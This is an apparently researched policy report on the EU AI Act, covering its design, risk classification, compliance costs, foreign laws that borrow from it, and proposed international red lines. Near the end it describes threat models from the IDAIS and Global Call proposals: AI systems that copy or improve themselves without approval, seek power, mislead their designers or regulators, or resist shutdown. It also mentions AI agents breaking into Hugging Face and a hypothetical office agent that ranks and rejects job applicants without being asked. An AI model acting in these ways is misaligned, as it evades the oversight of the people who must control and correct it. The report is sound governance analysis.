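The bans have the advantage that elected legislators set them in public, so a company can find out what is forbidden before it invests. Legislators can also add bans fairly quickly. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images broke in January 2026, and new bans applied by December.

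The Act divides duties along the supply chain according to who can carry them out. For example, an employer can't inspect the data behind a hiring program, and the software firm can't watch what recruiters do with the scores. The Act also leaves much of the detail of its rules for the most capable models to a code and standards, which are easier to revise than a law. Uuk, who helped shape these rules, cites the arrival of ChatGPT as evidence that AI law has to be adaptive.

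These are good arguments for particular parts of the Act, which a country could copy without the rest. Almada (2026), in *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*, doubts that the Act as a whole will become a "gold standard", partly because its legal architecture is so peculiar.

### Product rules and people's rights

Much of that peculiarity comes from product-safety law. Almada and Petit warn that product rules and fundamental rights may not combine well. For example, a hiring program that passed every check before sale might treat applicants fairly at one company and unfairly at another.

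One reply is that the Act also requires some deployers to assess how a system affects fundamental rights in their own setting. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this a comprehensive review that is mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems. That overstates the duty's scope, because it does not cover most private employers.

The better reply is that the Act was never meant to protect rights on its own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the 2021 draft was part of a package that included laws on online platforms, digital markets and data sharing. An applicant in the EU can also rely on discrimination and data protection law. But this reply is much weaker for a country that wants to import the Act. If the country has no strong discrimination law or data protection authority, it would get the technical files and CE markings without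 much of what makes rights enforceable.

### Lists of purposes and AI agents

AI agents are awkward to classify by their stated purpose because they carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as email and a web browser, and choose some of the steps themselves.

Suppose a supermarket manager tells an AI agent for general office work to fill a vacancy. The agent reads 300 CVs, ranks them, rejects most applicants and books five interviews. Its developer never advertised it for recruitment. Under the Act, the supermarket may have become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the agent's purpose, even though the manager never asked for a ranking and may not know there was one.

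Adding uses to the list wouldn't help here, because recruitment is already on it and the purpose emerges while the agent is working. Developers could reduce the problem by making their agents refuse such tasks or ask for confirmation first. The separate rules for general-purpose models work better against the other kind of danger from agents, such as hacking, because they apply whatever the provider says the model is for, but they do much less to protect people like the 295 who didn't get an interview.

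### Who writes the standards

Private standards bodies will largely decide what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means. Critics object that this is partly a question of value.

Suppose two programs each assess 1,000 job applicants, of whom 200 would do the job well. The first wrongly rejects 100 of the good applicants and makes no other mistakes. The second accepts all the good applicants but also 100 who would do the job badly. Both are 90% accurate. A busy employer might prefer the first, while most applicants would prefer the second, so a standard that required only 90% accuracy would implicitly favor one group's interests over the other's.

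*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by a volunteer member of France's standards committee on AI, argues that rights-oriented standards are "not self-evident" and need wide participation to be legitimate. But participation is uneven, a problem that the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) finds across sectors. Large companies can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few start-ups or charities can afford.

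Whoever writes the standards will have a great deal of influence, because most providers will follow them as the easiest way to show that they comply. Defenders of the system can point out that, legally, Parliament and the Council set the requirements, nobody has to follow a standard, and the Commission may write its own specifications if the standards are inadequate.

### How many systems are high-risk?

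In 2023 many companies could not tell whether the coming law would treat their systems as high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, examined 106 systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). The systems came from a public library of examples and covered ten business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. For each system, appliedAI asked whether it met the definition of AI, whether the Act would cover it, whether the Act would ban it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. The Act was still under negotiation, so appliedAI worked from drafts.

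It classified 19 systems as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the true share of high-risk systems could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Human resources was the clearest area, with nine of its ten systems classified as high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

Some of the doubts were about basic terms. One was whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair is a safety component of the machine if it runs on a separate computer. Another was whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on behalf of the police.

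These results are now mostly of historical interest. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that they predate the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and that the classification of some systems was unclear only because their descriptions lacked detail. Changes in the law have also settled some of the questions. The final Act excludes the detection of financial fraud from the credit-scoring entry, and under the 2026 amendment, repair-prediction software usually won't be a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

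The Commission's guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 and were meant to resolve many of the remaining doubts. The Commission released only a draft, on 19 May, after taking time to incorporate comments, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), explains the main concepts and gives practical examples. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's guidelines, although they are no more binding than its earlier ones.

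The appliedAI Institute for Europe's larger study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, was finished before the draft guidelines came out. It covers 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups. A language model helped classify them, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute could not classify 69 of the start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, it classed 25% as high-risk, 26% as having transparency duties and 48% as low-risk. The Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and the institute concluded that this estimate does not hold for German AI start-ups.

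This comparison is shakier than it looks. The Commission was counting applications, but the institute counted each start-up by its riskiest use, and the start-ups had about four uses each. If only 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, the share of start-ups with at least one would be:

1 − 0.93^4 ≈ 25%

High-risk uses will cluster within companies, since a recruitment start-up, for example, probably does several things with job applicants. The share of uses that are high-risk is therefore probably between 7% and 25%, which may or may not be above the Commission's range.

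### What compliance costs

The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimates that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk system. The Commission estimated the working time each requirement would take, priced it at average wages in the IT sector, and subtracted work that companies would do anyway. An outside check of the documentation would add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments, gave a negative opinion on a draft of this one.

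To get a total, the Commission assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, so that compliance would add 4% to 5%. It applied this to the share of AI investment that it expected to be high-risk. At the top of its range, with €65 billion of investment in 2025, the sum is:

€65 billion × 5% × 15% ≈ €490 million

The European Commission rounded the range to between €100 million and €500 million by 2025.

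This leaves out the quality management system, which may be the largest cost. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's supporting study, estimates that a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had such systems and that including the cost would be "misleading". That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but a new start-up selling recruitment software could spend more on its quality system than on developing its product. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) also notes that the Commission dropped some categories of cost that its contractors had included.

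The best-known higher estimate comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation. It puts the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicts a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. CEPS suspected that Mueller had multiplied a figure of 17% from the CEPS study by all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, and the numbers are consistent with this. The costs of all the requirements add up to about €29,000 for a €170,000 system, or 17%. The higher of the investment forecasts that the Commission used comes to €182 billion over those years, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

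CEPS objected that most AI isn't high-risk and that most companies already meet some of the requirements. If 10% of systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, the total falls to about €3 billion, even before accounting for existing compliance.

Mueller had a fair answer to the second objection. Tech Monitor quotes him as saying that if companies would do these things anyway, "surely that undermines the need for the law". A Commission spokesperson replied that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. The two positions can be reconciled. Employers pay for accuracy, so firms test whether a hiring program is accurate, but they have less reason to test how it treats the people it rejects, who aren't customers.

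The €31 billion figure still appears in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, although the article gives no source for it. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, writes that a firm with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a high-risk product. Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study for the lower figure, but that is about the top of the study's range for a firm of that size, which was €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The upper figure seems to be the sum of three numbers from the German AI Association, but half of that total is a yearly operating cost, not an initial one.

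Small firms should now pay less than these estimates suggest, because the 2026 amendment lets them use a simpler quality system. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecast savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the Commission's whole package of digital measures.

The developers of the largest models have a weaker case for objecting to the cost. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on Parliament's draft rules for them, budgeted for five full-time staff for three months per model, at San Francisco salaries. That is a small expense compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

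### Effects on investment and product launches

All the figures above are forecasts. Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk rules cost, because they don't apply until December 2027, but there is some evidence on whether the Act has already discouraged companies.

The most direct evidence is in GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI found 68 such cases in all and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of that period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

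Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, examined 4.7 million European patent applications and found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the EU's data protection law, its Green Deal or the AI Act. They also found that the EU did better than the US in AI patents. This is decent evidence that innovation didn't collapse, but it can't show that the Act did no harm, because patents record inventions rather than products or new companies, and the EU was also subsidising chips and AI research at the time.

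Surveys of companies are more negative. ACT | The App Association, an industry group, reports that small technology firms in the EU and UK lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year from delayed AI models and launches. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of European developers at small technology companies said in another survey that they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements. The firms estimated their own losses, and the AI Act isn't British law, so these results are better evidence about European regulation in general than about this Act.

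However, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the data protection law took effect in 2018, especially with newer companies and those that rely on data. Investment could fall in a similar way when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply.

### Other ways to regulate AI

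A government that doesn't want to copy the Act has several alternatives, which would deal very differently with a biased hiring program and with an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

**Sector-by-sector rules** put AI under the authorities that already supervise banks, hospitals or aircraft. A banking regulator knows far more about credit scoring than a general AI authority, and can adapt its rules to the sector. But recruitment often has no regulator of its own, so the hiring program could escape oversight altogether. The EU moved slightly toward this approach when it left AI in machinery mainly to machinery law.

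**Liability** makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Legislators don't need to predict how people will use AI, so liability suits AI agents well. Careful companies also avoid most of the cost. A hacked company could probably prove its losses, but a rejected job applicant might never learn that a program was biased, and few would sue over one job. Liability also deters poorly when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. In 2021 the Commission left liability to separate rules, which it proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025.

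**Licensing** requires a company to get an authority's approval before it sells a system, or perhaps even before it trains a model. It is the only one of these designs that always requires an independent check first, whereas the AI Act mostly relies on providers to assess themselves. But the authority needs enough experts to avoid long queues, which large companies cope with better than small ones. Licensing also gives the government a power it can use for other purposes. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europe's access to the best models than regulation is, after US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in 2026. Export controls differ from licences to sell at home, but they show how a government can use the power to decide who gets a model.

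**Laws that cover only frontier developers** apply to a handful of companies, so they cost little overall and let regulators concentrate their few specialists on the most dangerous models. They are well suited to the hacking agent, but they don't help the job applicant, because even a small model that the law doesn't cover can rank CVs badly. A country might accept that gap if the applicant could still complain under effective discrimination and data protection laws, but without those laws the applicant would have no protection.

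## How far have other countries followed the Act?

No country outside the EU has copied the entire Act. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have general AI laws in force that resemble it, but each left out large parts. A bill closer to the Act has been in Brazil's Congress since 2023. Canada's bill lapsed in 2025, and Colorado replaced its law before it applied. The United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom chose other approaches.

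### The theory of the Brussels effect

Much of the expectation that others would follow comes from a theory by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can influence rules around the world on its own, in areas such as privacy, antitrust and the environment. A company that wants to sell in the EU must follow EU rules there. If a second version of its product would cost more than it saves, the company sells the EU version everywhere. Bradford's theory has five conditions:

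- The EU market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The EU has the expertise and authority to write rules and enforce them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies can't cheaply divide their products or production between markets.

Lawyers speak of a de facto Brussels effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide, and a de jure effect when other countries copy the rules into their own law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both from the Act's direct reach over foreign companies. For example, the Act directly binds an Indian contractor that scores loan applicants for a bank in Frankfurt. The effect would be de facto if the contractor chose to use the same compliant software for a bank in Mumbai, and de jure if India passed a similar law.

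### The five conditions applied to AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied a version of these conditions to the Commission's 2021 proposal and tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act. Two months earlier, a Brookings article had predicted a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. It noted that EU lawmakers had cited the effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly.

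The EU's market is large, and multinational companies supply much of its AI. Most companies have stayed in that market, so it seems large enough to keep them there. The EU's share of a company's sales matters too, because a company that sells mostly in the EU has little reason to maintain a separate version of its product for other markets.

Siegmann and Anderljung also rated the EU's regulatory capacity as high, which now looks optimistic because the standards for high-risk systems are late and the AI Office is short of staff.

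The Act is stricter than most other AI laws, at least on paper, but rules don't spread just because they are strict. Bradford told the Revue Européenne du Droit that technology companies want people to associate them with the values in EU rules, and that this is why they don't adopt China's stricter rules on online speech.

The fourth condition holds less strongly for AI than for many goods. Consumers can't easily leave the EU, but a company can withhold a model from them. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore asked how much demand would fall if compliance made products more expensive or worse. They expected demand to stay fairly stable for some of the products the Act covers.

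The fifth condition is the most disputed. Suppose a firm that sells a hiring program has built a version that complies with the Act. Maintaining a separate version for other countries would cost €500,000 a year, while selling the compliant one there would add €200,000 in logging and support. The firm would sell the compliant version everywhere, and applicants in Canada would benefit from its bias checks. A label on AI-generated images is different, because a company can easily switch it off outside the EU and has a reason to do so if the label puts off even a few customers.

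Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected companies to apply requirements they must build in early, such as record-keeping and cybersecurity, outside the EU as well. They thought this most likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and some legal software. They expected less effect on credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and little effect from the bans, which remove products from the EU market instead of changing them. Most of these predictions are still untested because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

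### What companies have done so far

Some companies have kept products out of the EU. In 2024 Meta released image-reading versions of its Llama models under a licence that excluded people and companies based there. But GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused such delays, and large developers also held back some models in the UK, where the Act doesn't apply.

X's response to the Grok scandal shows that a company can restrict some uses of a product everywhere and others only where the law requires it. In January 2026 X said it had stopped all users from using Grok's account on the platform to edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It blocked the generation of new pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis only where such pictures are illegal. It isn't clear that the EU caused the worldwide restriction, since British and Californian authorities were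 also investigating.

Worldwide compliance seems most likely for the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing arguments about such compliance. According to Christoph (2026), companies can easily divide AI compliance between markets. To comply with the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. An AI company, however, can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documents only to European customers. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risks may eventually require changes to the model itself.

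Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code of Practice becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures all apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Each argument applies to some of the duties. A company can't limit the security of a model's weights to Europe, and once it has tested a model for biological risks, it has no reason to repeat the tests for Brazil. But it can filter requests differently in each country, and it has to submit its Model Report only to the AI Office. People outside the EU may therefore benefit from safer models without their governments seeing the reports.

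Even when a company follows the Code worldwide, the Code may not be the reason, since several large developers already had their own safety frameworks.

### Laws that borrow from the Act

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that few countries had copied the Act. It named Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the Act but lacks the oversight to enforce them, and said that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. More countries have since followed the Act, although their laws copy it less closely.

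| Jurisdiction | Shared with the Act | Missing or different | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Duties for sensitive uses, AI labels, a compute threshold | No list of bans, very low fines | In force; fines suspended until January 2027 |
| Vietnam | Risk classes, conformity assessment, AI labels | Government decides much of the detail | In force; older systems have until 2027 |
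| Kazakhstan | Risk classes, many of the bans | Much less detail on high-risk systems | In force |
| Brazil | Risk classes, bans, high-risk duties | Payment for creators, ban on some weapons | Before the lower house |
| Colorado | Duties for developers and deployers | Revision dropped the main preventive duties | Revised law applies from January 2027 |
| Canada | Duties for high-impact systems | Much detail left to later rules | Lapsed in January 2025 |
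| Japan | One law for AI in general | No fines or high-risk class | In force |
| United Kingdom | Little | Existing regulators apply existing laws | No general AI law |
| China | AI labels, duties for generative AI | Separate rules for each type of service | In force |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Only frontier developers | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
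| US federal government | Access to frontier models | Voluntary, alongside export controls | Operating since June 2026 |

**South Korea's** AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that make or strongly influence decisions about hiring, loans or medical care. The lawyer's guide *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026) explains that a business must check before launch whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm if it is unsure. The business must also tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label generated content.

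The Korean law has no list of prohibited practices like the one in Article 5. Its highest fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, compared with €15 million or more for breaches of the EU's high-risk rules. The law is also partly industrial policy, and amendments in July added measures to promote AI in the public sector. 이 notes that a company doesn't fall under the law merely because it uses AI for internal work. Some employers may therefore escape duties that the EU would impose on them as deployers.

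Korea has concentrated on guidance instead of penalties in the first year, and Amazon's cloud business recommends this approach as a reference for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the law for leaving it unclear who has which duties, and for lacking good ways to assign blame and compensate people when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. Even so, Korea's duties for hiring and credit systems took effect almost two years before the EU's will.

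Brazil's bill 2338 is probably the closest foreign counterpart to the Act. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). Vilela describes four risk levels, from excessive to low, with bans at the top level on some crime prediction and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. The weapons ban goes further than the EU Act, which exempts military AI. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explains that the bill would also make AI developers pay rights holders. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reports that a companion government bill would set up a national system of AI regulators.

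Brazil's AI bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur hadn't finished the report and the Chamber needed an agreement with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reports that Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections.

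Brazilian legislators are still open to EU models of regulation. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026) reports that by 3 December the Chamber had passed a bill similar to the EU's Digital Markets Act, despite resistance from American technology companies.

**Vietnam's** AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and gives separate duties to developers, providers and deployers. It requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems and labels for AI-generated content. The law leaves the government to decide which systems are high-risk, so its strictness depends heavily on those decisions.

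**Kazakhstan's** law, in force since January 2026, borrowed more of the bans. It prohibits manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race, and live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Unlike the EU's, its ban on emotion recognition isn't limited to workplaces and schools, but it doesn't apply when people consent. An employer could therefore ask staff to agree, although the EU banned the practice at work partly because workers lack the power to refuse. The law is much less detailed than the Act on data, testing and human oversight.

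**Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers, such as employers and lenders, would have needed a risk management programme and impact assessments. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it that May. The new version drops those preventive duties, so it does less to make anyone test a system before using it. It concentrates on telling people about automated decisions, explaining bad outcomes and letting people ask for human review, which helps rejected applicants complain.

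**Canada's** Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The bill originally left even the definition of "high-impact" to later rules. Amendments the government proposed in 2023 would have brought it closer to the EU Act. The bill lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, and the next government did not bring it back in that form.

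### Why the copies are partial

Schwab and colleagues' survey of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions address uses of AI nearly four times as often as a system's capabilities.

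One reason is that copying the Act brings a country little benefit. The EU's data protection law allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate, which gave other governments a reason to adopt similar rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought similar pressure was implausible for AI because the proposed Act had no comparable clause. A Korean company that follows Korean law must still meet the Act's requirements to sell in Spain. That explains the Korean industry's view that EU enforcement has little effect at home but matters to companies expanding abroad, as reported by 이 and 남 (2026) in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

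The EU's own retreat probably matters too, because it is hard to persuade another parliament to adopt requirements that the EU has just postponed. CEPA describes a "Washington Pull" that draws Europe toward looser American rules, and notes that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further digital reforms. ECDPM's *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’* argues that the effect is changing rather than disappearing, since countries such as India, Brazil and Japan were already developing their own digital rules.

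### Copying the weaknesses

Wider copying of the Act wouldn't necessarily have been good, even for the EU. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that because the Act follows product-safety law, it gives only limited protection to some of the values that EU policy is meant to promote, such as fundamental rights. Countries that copy the Act also adopt this limitation. They think the EU has made the problem worse by trying to shape other instruments, including the Council of Europe's convention, along the same lines. Spreading the Act's approach could therefore undermine the values the Act is meant to protect.

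The argument is strongest for countries with weak courts and regulators. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) summarises similar concerns that EU rules may not fit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce them. Rules copied from an older EU law may have changed little in practice. More than a dozen countries modelled rules on the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that the directive led to little litigation even in the EU.

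Almada and Radu's warning applies less to the laws and bills actually modelled on the Act. Brazil's bill adds rights for people affected by AI, and Colorado's revised law consists largely of such rights. Both moved away from product safety regulation. The warning applies more to Vietnam, which borrowed conformity assessment.

### Countries that chose otherwise

Japan's 2025 AI law covers AI in general but has no high-risk category and no fines. The government can investigate harmful practices and give advice, and businesses are expected to cooperate. The UK relies on existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicines. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it has no power to stop a model's release, even if it finds a dangerous ability.

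**China** regulates AI one type of service at a time. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, for synthetic media such as deepfakes in January 2023, and for public generative AI services that August. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the US to borrow from the EU because it had done so before, but noted that Chinese regulators had already acted before the EU in some areas. They also expected China to leave out protections against the state's own use of AI.

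**California's** SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. **New York's** RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law regulates hiring programs or credit scoring. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the EU's rules.

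The **US federal government** has no general AI law, and President Trump has tried to stop states from making their own. An executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's law by name. Another order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government's approach amounts to licensing in practice.

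The American federal approach is tougher than the Act in one respect, since the AI Office doesn't approve models before release. It is also far less predictable. The Act sets out what providers must do and how large a fine they risk, but the American system gives companies no comparable list of conditions for keeping their models available.

### EU influence or parallel invention?

Two countries may pass similar laws because one copied the other or because both faced the same problem, and Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledged that these causes are hard to tell apart. Timing can rule out copying in some cases. The British government announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, three months before the Council and Parliament added theirs to the 2026 amendment, so Britain can't have copied the EU's ban.

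Unusual details shared by two laws are better evidence of borrowing than shared aims. Any government might decide to regulate AI in hiring, but it is much less likely to come up independently with Kazakhstan's combination of bans on subliminal manipulation, social scoring, biometric categorisation and live identification in public places. Those bans almost certainly derive from the Act. Korea's compute threshold of 10^26 operations suggests a different source, because it matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI rather than the EU's 10^25.

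Drafting records, such as committee reports that cite the Act, would help to settle the less obvious cases, as would reactions to changes in the EU. Korea kept to its January 2026 start date after the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which suggests it wasn't simply following Brussels. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's influence abroad is better understood as experimentalist governance, in which governments try their own versions and learn from each other's results. That describes Korea and Brazil better than Bradford's theory does, since their reason for adopting rules wasn't that companies had already made them the global norm.

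The best evidence that the EU has influenced companies' behavior elsewhere would be a safety practice that the Code requires, that no other law requires, and that developers didn't follow before 2025. If developers also applied it to models they don't sell in the EU, EU influence would be the most likely explanation. California's law makes such a practice harder to find, because a company that publishes a worldwide safety framework may now be doing so to comply with that law.

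## What international red lines have been proposed?

Proposals for international red lines range from a list that fits on a page to a draft treaty that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Some are mainly meant to stop people using AI in harmful ways, while others are meant to stop companies building superintelligence at all.

### Five lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists from China, the United States and other countries. In March 2024 a meeting in Beijing produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five lines:

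- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system should be unable to copy itself, improve itself or build others of similar or greater ability unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
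- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The line on deception protects the other four, because nobody could rely on tests of a system that hides what it can do.

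The scientists also suggested how to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. A country whose rules fell short of a global standard would lose access to other markets. The AI Act reaches foreign companies in a similar way, but this penalty would fall on whole countries.

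The statement does not quantify terms such as "substantially" and "unduly". It also permits more self-improvement than its heading suggests. A developer would arguably stay within the red line if AI agents designed a more capable model and an engineer approved the training run and helped set it up.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese AI company Z.ai,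 and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act.

The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines and have them working and enforced by the end of 2026. The organisers would accept less by that date, either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a statement by willing governments that opens talks on a treaty.

The Global Call has no fixed list, and its organisers say they do not endorse any particular line. They do give examples. People would not be allowed to use AI for:

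- launching nuclear weapons or taking critical command decisions about them
- killing people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- posing as a human without disclosing that it is AI
- generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with persuasion beyond the level of human experts.

Other examples of proposed red lines concern the AI systems themselves. They would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and the deployment of systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction. They would also forbid developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, or that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

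Leaving the list open made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign. It also means a government could claim to have answered the call by banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, which is the easiest line on the list because the US and China already accept the principle.

The organisers report that the same six concerns came up independently in each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging but limited evidence of global agreement, because the organisers chose whom to invite and people already interested in red lines were the most likely to come.

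Human rights groups take a different approach. Participants in consultations held in Geneva said that red lines must draw on the knowledge of affected communities, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the UN human rights office recommends states prohibit AI in policing, border control, welfare and military operations wherever they cannot effectively reduce its risks. That would go further than the AI Act, which does not prohibit border guards from using AI to infer travellers' emotions.

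### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which turns the idea into a draft treaty, reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

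The statement permits all AI short of superintelligence. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves, or how to recognise superintelligence before someone builds it. Early recognition matters because a ban that took effect only once a system clearly outperformed people at everything would come too late.

### The calls of September 2026

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more of the proposals concentrated on AI that acts or improves by itself.

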